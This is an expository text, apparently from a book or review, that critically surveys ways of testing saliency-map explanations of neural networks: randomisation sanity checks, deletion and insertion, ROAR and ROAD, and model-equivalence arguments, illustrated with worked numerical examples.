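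Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that randomised the training labels instead of the weights. They shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. These networks could only have memorised the labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. The maps from gradients and SmoothGrad differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, and Grad-CAM's maps became more broken up. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many signs flipped but the shape of the digit stayed clearly visible, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps of a working classifier.

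The failing methods closely resemble an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Of the methods tested, guided backpropagation and its variants gave the maps most similar to an edge detector's output. Adebayo and colleagues also gave the network a photograph with everything except its edges blacked out. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much as they had for the full photograph.

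### How the photograph gets into the map

There are at least three ways for a map to resemble the photograph without any help from training. The simplest is multiplication by the input, which both gradient times input and integrated gradients involve. Take a row of four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), so two black pixels and then two white ones. Suppose a trained network's gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, −0.3) and a random network's is (−0.9, 0.4, −0.6, 0.7). The products are

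trained: (0, 0, 0.8, −0.3)

random: (0, 0, −0.6, 0.7)

The two maps have opposite signs at both white pixels, and their rank correlation is −1. Without the signs, both maps show two blank pixels followed by two bright ones, and the correlation is 0.78. For this row, no pair of gradients could give a correlation below 0.78 without the signs, as long as neither gradient is zero at a white pixel. Adebayo and colleagues did the same with real images, multiplying each by random vectors in place of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most of the image was black.

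Convolution can also make a map show the edges in an image, even when the map is the plain gradient. In a network with one filter, a ReLU, and an output that adds up the filter's responses at every position, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby responses are positive. In an evenly coloured area, either all of them are positive or none are, so the gradient is the same throughout, but at an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it.

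A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let the pixels be 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and let the filter have the arbitrary weights (2, −4, 1). In the flat parts the filter gives −1 or −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Only at the fourth pixel, where the filter covers 1, 1 and 3, is the response positive: 2 − 4 + 3 = 1. The gradient for the whole row is therefore

(0, 0, 2, −4, 1, 0, 0, 0)

This map marks only the edge, although the filter has never learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they don't prove it.

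Guided backpropagation's maps depend more strongly on the photograph, and Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They started with a small convolutional network with random weights and showed that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

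The argument applies to each image patch separately. A random filter responds to a patch only if its weights point partly in the same direction as the patch's pixel values, and the ReLU sets the other filters' outputs to zero. The filters that respond all partly resemble the patch but differ in other ways. Adding them together cancels the differences and leaves a faint copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation computes this kind of sum because it discards negative signals and adds the responding filters with positive weights only. The ordinary gradient adds the same filters with positive and negative weights in equal measure, so they cancel out to noise.

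This works because the filters are small. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues calculate that on the order of a thousand such filters would be enough for a close copy of the photograph. In a network where every unit takes in the whole photograph, guided backpropagation gave only noise with 4,096 units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller photograph, the copy was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

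In VGG-16, a much deeper network, random weights again gave a copy with all the fine detail. Trained weights gave a partial copy because the early layers of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so plain patches and the background fade. The map looks more like an explanation when the animal remains and the lawn behind it disappears, but this filtering hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would still see a panda, but the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

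They also kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised only the layers after them, which combine the features into classes. The guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as the one from the fully trained network. The method therefore reflects which patterns the network's filters have learned to respond to, but shows very little about how the network gets from those patterns to "panda".

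### Integrated gradients and the minus signs

Part of this dispute predates the main experiment. The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) claimed that trained and random networks produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent.

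Sundararajan and Taly reply that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network. Two maps that share that many zeros will have a high rank correlation once the signs are removed. They show that even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation of more than 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions.

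When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and the random network's maps dropped to about 0.4. Multiplication by the image produces about that much correlation by itself, since they got 0.42 when they multiplied the digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors. When they used all the pixels and kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

They also point out that in a random network the logits for the image and the baseline are almost equal, so by completeness the attributions sum to nearly zero. Software normally hides this by stretching each map to fill the full range of brightness, which makes a map with a total near zero look as vivid as any other.

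*Sanity Checks* came out after this reply and reports results with and without signs. On Inception v3 with signs kept, integrated gradients does exactly as well as the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues still warn about visual inspection, and argue that a property like completeness won't affect how people perceive a map if the property isn't visible in it.

If the two sides had to share one conclusion, I would say that the attribution values pass the test but the pictures drawn from them often fail it. Sundararajan and Taly come close to agreeing, since they accept that people look at the pictures rather than the values and that careless drawing can lose information. They also say outright that they have not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy, only that this experiment doesn't show them to be untrustworthy. Using different colours for positive and negative attributions helps,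 but the object's outline, which is what makes a map persuasive, is still visible.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from the multiplication. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Without it, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third stage on. They recommend comparing both versions. However, the version without the factor is an average gradient and lacks completeness, because its values no longer add up to the change in the logit.

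### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a different objection, that the maps for a trained network and a random one might look alike because both are right. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the same problem, since most show one object in the middle.

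Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere that a random one has no reason to prefer:

- In one task, half of the MNIST digits had lost their bottom half, and the network had to say whether a digit was complete.
- In another, some images contained a rectangle or a circle next to the digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
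- A third task put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of them determined the label. The network got about 77% of these right.

On all of these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave visibly different maps for the trained and the random network. For the espresso and the baboon, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's covered only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

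The evidence is a set of example maps, judged by eye, for only two methods. It does show that "guided backpropagation is independent of the model" is too strong as a general claim. It also fits with the mathematics of Nie and colleagues, because a network that has learned to tell espressos from baboons may have convolutional filters that let the patches of an espresso through and block those of a baboon. But it doesn't show that the X-ray map is reliable, because a method can respond to training in a task designed to reveal that response and still give the same picture for trained and untrained networks in the task that a hospital cares about.

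Results for text differ again. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Integrated gradients passed with and without the multiplication. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the attributions for those numbers. Text has no outline to preserve, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues think the effects of the multiplication mostly cancel in the sum.

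### Noise, and what survives randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should respond to the weights. They object to using the similarity scores to rank methods, which treats the method whose maps change most as the best. Five of the six researchers helped to invent LRP, which does badly in such rankings, so they have a stake in the matter, but their main argument is a proof that anyone can check.

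For a patch in two maps A and B, SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, which measures how far the values rise and fall together, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1. If the covariance is 0.5, the term is about 0.5, and if the covariance is 0, the term is almost 0. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance isn't negative, those with a covariance of zero get the lowest expected SSIM. A procedure that ignores the network and draws fresh random noise every time has exactly that property. It would therefore get the best possible score in a test of whether maps depend on the network.

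They prove the same for rank correlation. This matters because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so a gradient map may change a lot under randomisation partly because it was already noisy. The SSIM formula may also explain Grad-CAM's odd scores. Grad-CAM maps are often blank over much of the photograph, and where two maps are both blank, their averages, variances and covariance are all zero, so only the formula's constants remain and the score is 1.

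The second argument is that cascading randomisation starts at the top of the network, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of its stages. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from its twelfth layer up, the lake and the grass stayed unimportant in the LRP maps, and the outline of a fish and the fingers holding it stayed prominent.

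Strong signals tend to survive too. Random weights are as likely to be large for one unit as for another, so the units that were most active below the random layers usually still contribute most. Binder and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a weakly active group of units contributes more than a strongly active one. The chance is about 3% for two groups of equal size where every unit in one is at least ten times as active as any unit in the other.

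Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the originals, because much of the signal bypassed the random layer. A map that changed completely would therefore have been wrong.

These arguments are strongest against comparisons in which only some layers are random. They don't explain why a map would stay similar once every layer is random, as guided backpropagation's maps did on Inception v3. The image recovery that Nie and colleagues describe explains that better.

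Binder and colleagues also report that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when they blur the highest-scoring regions of a photograph and measure how far the prediction falls. This test therefore ranks the methods in nearly the opposite order to the random-weight test. The difference may arise because blurring the animal hurts almost any classifier, so a map that copies the animal from the photograph can do well without containing much information about the class. But Binder and colleagues reasonably argue that blurring at least tests the trained network that people will use, rather than one with random weights.

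### Repairs to the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two of the same researchers, proposes changes to fix these problems. One is to randomise the layers from the bottom up. Randomising a single layer at either end reduced accuracy on ImageNet to chance, but the maps changed more when that layer was at the bottom, because no trained filters remained below it to shape the signal. Methods that had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, including guided backpropagation, were more sensitive to them in this test.

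To reduce noise, Hedström and colleagues also averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing maps, as SmoothGrad does. The scores of gradient maps got markedly worse and those of guided backpropagation hardly changed, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless a lot of noise remains after the averaging, noise can't be the main reason for the gap between methods.

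Their other version of the test drops similarity scores altogether. It sorts the attributions in a map into 100 bins by value and computes the entropy of the result, which is low when most attributions are nearly equal and high when they are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy once the whole network is random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

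A map of pure noise starts with high entropy, which can't rise much, so the map no longer gets a top score. In some settings, though, LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below the noise map. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original ranking. This version of the test ignores where pixels are, because the bins record only how many pixels have each value. If randomisation moved a highlight from the bird to the sky without changing its shape, the entropy would stay the same and the score would be zero.

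Hedström and colleagues compared the three versions using their own scoring system, which rates from 0 to 1 how consistent a test's results are under small disturbances and how strongly they react to large ones. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, the entropy version scored highest in nine, the averaging version in seven and the original test in none. However, many of the differences were within the margin of error, and no version scored above 0.74.

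### What a pass or a failure supports

If a map looks the same when every layer is random, it comes from the photograph and the design of the network. It can't show what training did, so it is no use for finding faults in a model or bad labels in its training data. Adebayo and colleagues describe the test as a way to rule out a method for a particular job, and say they don't intend it as a verdict on existing methods. A failure with only the top layers random is much weaker evidence against a method, because a faithful map may have good reason to stay similar.

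Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights in some way. The map could still depend on the wrong weights or be noise. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass.

Even a yes or no answer needs a threshold, and the researchers don't agree on one. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tried changed at least a little, so they say all the methods pass, including guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues looked at similar maps and judged that guided backpropagation fails. Someone with a particular classifier will find it more useful to run the comparison on that classifier and its own images, with all the layers random and the maps drawn exactly as users will see them. If those users couldn't tell which map came from the trained network, they shouldn't rely on the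 map to judge what the network has learned, whatever the rank correlation.

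## Testing maps by removing the highlighted pixels

Researchers can test a saliency map by removing the pixels it ranks highest from the image and measuring how the trained network's prediction changes. If the map is faithful, removing those pixels should weaken the prediction more than removing others. The random-weight test doesn't check this, because it only compares maps with one another. Occlusion maps come from the same kind of edit, but here the edit tests a map made by another method.

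### Deletion and insertion

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, credit Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) with popularising the two usual versions of the test, deletion and insertion. Deletion goes as follows:

1. Rank the pixels, or small patches of them, by their scores in the map.
2. Remove the highest-ranked few per cent, for example by painting them grey.
3. Run the network and record the probability it gives to the class.
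4. Repeat with the next few per cent until nothing is left of the image.
5. Plot the probabilities and measure the area under the curve.

If a map is faithful, deleting its highest-ranked pixels first should make the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The probability should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

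Suppose a classifier gives "sparrow" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph whose four quarters contain the bird's head, its body, a branch and the sky. One saliency map ranks the quarters in that order, from most to least important, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Quarters removed | Probability, head removed first | Probability, sky removed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
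| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so its area is 0.25 times the average of the probabilities at its two ends:

head first: 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.25

sky first: 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.65 + 0.3) = 0.675

The first map scores better. Its insertion curve is the sky-first column read from the bottom up, because restoring the head first produces the same images as removing it last. Its insertion area is therefore 0.675.

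Both tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the head 97% of the credit gets the same result as one that gives the head 26% and the body 25%, if both rank the pixels in the same order. The tests also work poorly when features can substitute for each other. In the earlier example, where either a or b alone was enough for the full output, the deletion curve is the same whichever is removed first, so it can't help choose between integrated gradients and Shapley values.

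### Damaged images and strange ones

A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall even if the missing pixels didn't matter. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on whole photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

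A steep deletion curve is therefore weak evidence until someone compares it with the curve for a random ranking. The same doubt applies to the scores from Elisha and colleagues, who blacked out pixels. It may be one reason why pixel-removal tests and random-weight tests give different results about which methods are best.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every image in the training and test sets and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. Then they trained new networks from random weights on the edited training images and measured their accuracy on the edited test images. Because the new networks are trained on images with grey areas, such areas are no longer unfamiliar input at test time. If accuracy is still low,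 the removed pixels probably held information that the network needed.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on three datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs), Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds) and Food 101 (75,750 photographs of dishes). Accuracy on unedited images was 76.68% for ImageNet, 66.65% for Birdsnap and 84.54% for Food 101. They compared 18 ways of scoring pixels and trained five networks on each edited dataset, so that chance differences between training runs wouldn't decide the result. They also ran a companion test that kept the top pixels and removed the rest, but the methods scored almost the same on it. The two tests together required 540 edited datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

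Two controls ranked pixels without using the network, one at random and the other with an edge detector. Any saliency method worth using should beat both.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, on every dataset and at every fraction removed. The gap was largest at 90%. They also did no better than the edge detector. The differences among the three were small. With 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst were 3.62 percentage points apart on ImageNet, 4.22 on Birdsnap and 5.17 on Food 101. SmoothGrad also did worse than the random ranking, and when applied to gradients and integrated gradients, it did worse than a single unsmoothed map.

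Two variants of SmoothGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring the scores of a single map, without noisy copies, raised gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation slightly above random. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so most of that gain must come from strongly negative scores, which move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The basic methods therefore did poorly partly because they ranked strong evidence against a class as the least important part of the image.

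### What retraining changes

Retraining answers one objection but raises another, because the retrained network is not the one that the map explains. For example, a faithful map for the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow ranks the snow first. When ROAR removes the snow from every photograph and retrains, the new network learns to use the animals instead. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a poor score even though the map is faithful to the original network.

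Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have held the same information. They remove several different fractions of the pixels because, in the second case, they expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the interchangeable features are gone. But a map that ranks the snow first and the wolf last would produce that drop only after most of the pixels had been removed, as a worthless map would.

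Hooker and colleagues compared deletion with and without retraining on artificial data. They made 16 features, only four of which contained any information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important, the worst ranking possible. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12. With retraining, it held until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones. They count this as a success for ROAR, because deletion without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

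However, all 16 features also contained a shared noise signal, and the best linear model uses the 12 "useless" features to subtract that noise from the other four. The trained model did depend on those 12 features, so deletion without retraining gave the correct result for that model. After retraining, a model could cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. ROAR measures where the data holds information about the label, which is different from what a particular network uses.

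*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization (2019)* points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map traces a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise species by their silhouettes. Accuracy then stays high, so the map looks worse than it is.

Rong and colleagues (2022) identified this leak of information through the mask's shape and designed ROAD ("remove and debias") to reduce it. Filling the removed pixels with a fixed colour makes every hole conspicuous, so ROAD fills them in a way that is meant to keep the edited image similar to those the network was trained on. This makes the outline of the hole harder to detect, and the network is less likely to fail simply because the image is strange.

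### Blurring a map improves its score

ROAD doesn't solve everything. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. They began with two rankings that contain no information about any network. One removes random single pixels and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, these were the accuracies after retraining:

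| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but can't recover a head that is completely missing. ROAR treats low accuracy as a sign of a good map, so the rectangle easily gets the better score.

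They then blurred real maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Another kind of smoothing, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby, improved them in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively. Only Grad-CAM had mixed results, probably because its maps are already smooth.

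Blurring might still make a noisy map more useful, even though the inequality shows that it adds no information. Similarly, the average of ten noisy measurements of a table contains no more information than the measurements themselves, but it is a better guide to the table's length than any one of them. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias, because it had no information to begin with.

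Song and colleagues also use a two-bit example to prove that a map's score can improve when the map loses information about the model. The first bit is the label and the second is a coin toss. If a model relies on the second bit, a correct map ranks that bit first. Removing it leaves the label in the input, so the retrained model is perfectly accurate, which gives the map the worst possible score. An incorrect map that always ranks the first bit highest gets the best possible score, because removing that bit reduces the retrained model's accuracy to chance.

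Because of this bias, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have won the original ROAR comparison partly through the shape of their masks. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information (2021)* reports a similar case on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than InputIBA until the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps, which made the two about equal. But blurriness doesn't explain why plain gradients lost to random pixels, since random pixels are also scattered.

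Song and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using ROAR but report how blurry each method's masks are alongside its score. On their three datasets, a linear fit using blurriness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, so a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing how blurry the masks are.

### Breast scans

Retraining is too slow for most users, who still rely on plain deletion and insertion. Poolpol and colleagues examined how much the details of those tests matter in a medical case. Their network uses a three-dimensional MRI scan of one breast to classify it as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A vision transformer processes the scan slice by slice, and a second transformer combines the slices. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing, and the network was right 57% of the time.

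They removed patches in 5% steps, using four methods. Three replaced the patch with black, white, or the darkest value in the same scan, where the black and white values were outside the range of the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to a patch, which removes it from the computation without replacing it.

The table below shows four of the methods Poolpol and colleagues compared. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and feature maps position by position. The scores are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. For the last column, they averaged each method's maps over the three classes, so that the map no longer explained any particular diagnosis.

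| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking | Attention masking, classes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 | 0.421 |

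With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random ranking. All the scores are close to 1/3, which is what an even guess among three classes would give, so the first few black patches probably ruined the output wherever they were. With attention masking, HiResCAM is clearly better than random, but a hospital that ran only the black-patch test might conclude that it is useless.

In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, the way patches were replaced changed how far the methods scored from random much more than it changed their order. The researchers conclude that the ranking depends strongly on how patches are removed, which is a stronger claim than their scores support. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the first two places in all four versions of the test, with differences between the two well within the margin of error. HiResCAM comes last of the four methods in the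 table every time. The lower places are also uncertain because the researchers report two different deletion scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for the same version of the GMAR method under attention masking.

Other choices mattered more. On insertion, HiResCAM rose to third place with 0.583, well ahead of Grad-SAM at 0.525, although it had scored worse than Grad-SAM on deletion. Averaging over the classes had the largest effect, moving Grad-CAM from joint first to last among the four, not far from random. Plain attention maps, which are the same for every class, scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. Grad-CAM therefore looks much more faithful than attention when it has its usual access to the class, but less faithful when it doesn't. Both comparisons are valid, but the first is closer to actual use, because a doctor who asks why the network called a lesion malignant needs a map for "malignant".

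Poolpol and colleagues say the result can also depend on the patch size and on whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the true class, but they didn't vary either choice. The choice of class could matter a lot here, since the model misclassifies 43% of the scans.

### Sharper maps with worse scores

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs. They compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, which takes a weighted average of the gradients in each feature map instead of a simple one. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little of its surroundings. Most people would probably prefer the tighter maps.

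The broader Grad-CAM maps scored better on these tests than the sharper Grad-CAM++ maps. Across 200 images, with pixels removed by blurring, the deletion area was 0.081 for Grad-CAM, 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.211 for random pixels. The insertion areas were 0.888, 0.774 and 0.605. Ahmed and Syfullah also multiplied each photograph by its own map, so that areas with a score of zero disappeared, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. The average drop was 53.71% with Grad-CAM and 97.40% with Grad-CAM++. They conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, which the sharper maps leave out.

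The last of these tests can't support that conclusion, because a smaller map hides more of the photograph and Ahmed and Syfullah don't control for map size. For example, two maps for a network that uses only the fingers might both peak there, but one fades to zero at the edge of the fingers, leaving 5% of the photograph visible, while the other fades to zero at the edge of the hand, leaving 20%. The network was never trained on images of fingers surrounded by darkness, so it may well fail on the first image even though the first map is more accurate.

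The insertion result is better evidence because both methods have restored the same number of pixels at every step. Grad-CAM's pixels brought the prediction back sooner, as expected if the whole hand matters. But a tight map gives almost everything outside the fingers a score near zero, so its ranking of those pixels is close to arbitrary, and the area under the full curve includes the steps that restore them. Comparing the two curves over only the first few per cent of pixels would show whether the tight map chose its top pixels poorly or just ranked the rest poorly.

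Ahmed and Syfullah also say that the gap between Grad-CAM and random pixels confirms that the network relies on the highlighted region. Random pixels are a weak control, since removing scattered pixels does much less damage than removing a solid patch. A fairer control would be a map of the same shape in a random position, or one from another photograph. The network may well rely on the highlighted region, because it is hard to see how else it could read a hand sign, but this comparison adds little evidence that it does.

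### Training a model to produce better maps

If a measure can favour a map for the wrong reasons, training a model to score well on it carries an obvious risk. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained vision-language models with a reward for good maps. Their map adds up the direct contributions of each part of the image to the words the model writes, passing them through the words of its reasoning on the way to the answer. People had drawn a box around the part of each image needed to answer the question, and the reward was

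reward = (saliency inside the box) / (saliency in the whole image)

The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made responses with above-average rewards more likely. Correct answers and proper formatting earned rewards too.

After training, the share of saliency inside the boxes rose to 30.08%, from 19.26% for the original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The highest point of the map fell inside the box 38.63% of the time, up from 24.49%. Twelve volunteers rated ten examples, and their average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. Gong and colleagues treat the overlap with the boxes as a measure of faithful reasoning, but a box records where a person thinks the model should look, and the training rewarded the overlap itself. The model could have increased the overlap by shifting its direct contributions into the boxes while information from elsewhere in the image reached the answer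 by indirect routes that the map leaves out.

They ran deletion and insertion tests, with good results. On one set of captioned photographs, removing the 5% of pixels ranked highest by their map left a normalised score of 70.96, compared with 76.42 for the best competing method (lower is better). These tests used a smaller version of the original model, before any training with the new reward, so they support the method of making maps but don't show how the training affected the maps.

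The best evidence about the trained model comes from adding noise to images. Weak noise inside the boxes lowered the original model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, from 70.8% to 60.8%, and the trained model's by 16.4, from 74.4% to 58%. This suggests that the trained model relies more on the boxed regions. Gong and colleagues also claim that noise in the background hurts the trained model less. The headings in their table appear to be in the wrong order, since stronger noise would otherwise do less harm than weaker noise. With the headings rearranged, weaker background noise lowered accuracy by 8 points for the trained model and 6.9 for the original, and stronger noise lowered it by 15.4 for both. The results don't support the claim with the headings in either order.

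Averaged over nine tests of visual question answering, the model was also 1.5% more accurate than one trained without the saliency reward. So the reward probably improved what the model attends to. The gain doesn't show whether the model's maps became more faithful, because a map can become a better or worse account of what the model uses even when the model attends to the right region. Running deletion and insertion on the same model before and after training would test this.

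## When the map and the model's behaviour come apart

Another way to test a saliency method is to look for two networks that always give the same answers but get different maps, or that behave differently but get the same map. In the first case, something other than the networks' behaviour has shaped the maps. In the second, nobody can tell from the map which behaviour to expect. Researchers have found pairs of both kinds, often with only a few lines of algebra.

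### Black as 0 or black as −1

Software can store a greyscale image with black as 0 and white as 1, or with black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that differ only in which scale they expect. A unit in the first layer multiplies the pixels x by its weights w, adds up the products and then adds a constant, its bias b. If every image changes from x to x + m, the second network keeps the same weights but uses the bias b − w·m:

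w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every first-layer unit gets the same value as before, so the later layers and the outputs are identical too. The gradients also stay the same, so the two networks reach their answers in the same way.

Some maps change even though the model's output doesn't. The earlier toy classifier has a gradient of (3, 0.5), so pixel values of 0.1 and 0.9 have gradient-times-input scores of 0.3 and 0.45. On the other scale, the same pixels are −0.9 and −0.1, and a bias of 3.5 keeps the logit at 0.75, but the scores become −2.7 and −0.05. Both scores have changed sign, and the first pixel now has the larger score in absolute terms.

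Kindermans and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits with a three-layer network with 1,024 units per layer. Both versions were 98.3% accurate. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and LRP gave different ones. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging. Integrated gradients gave identical maps with a black baseline but different ones with a zero baseline, since zero is black on one scale and white on the other.

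They then added a checkerboard to every image instead of a uniform value, and corrected the biases as before. The checkerboard showed up in the maps from integrated gradients, even with the black baseline.

For integrated gradients, adding m to the baseline as well as to the image fixes the problem. The difference between them stays the same, and so do the gradients along the path and the map. The problem therefore affects people who set a baseline without checking how the software prepares its images. This is an easy mistake to make because many programs subtract the average colour first, after which an array of zeros no longer represents black. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which removes this kind of shift, but they warn that it doesn't protect against every transformation.

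### Adding the same function to every logit

A larger gap opens at the other end of the network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add one function g(x) to the logits of all the classes. The softmax then gives

e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

because the factor e^g appears in every term and cancels. Every probability stays the same for every image, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any function, the new gradients can look like anything.

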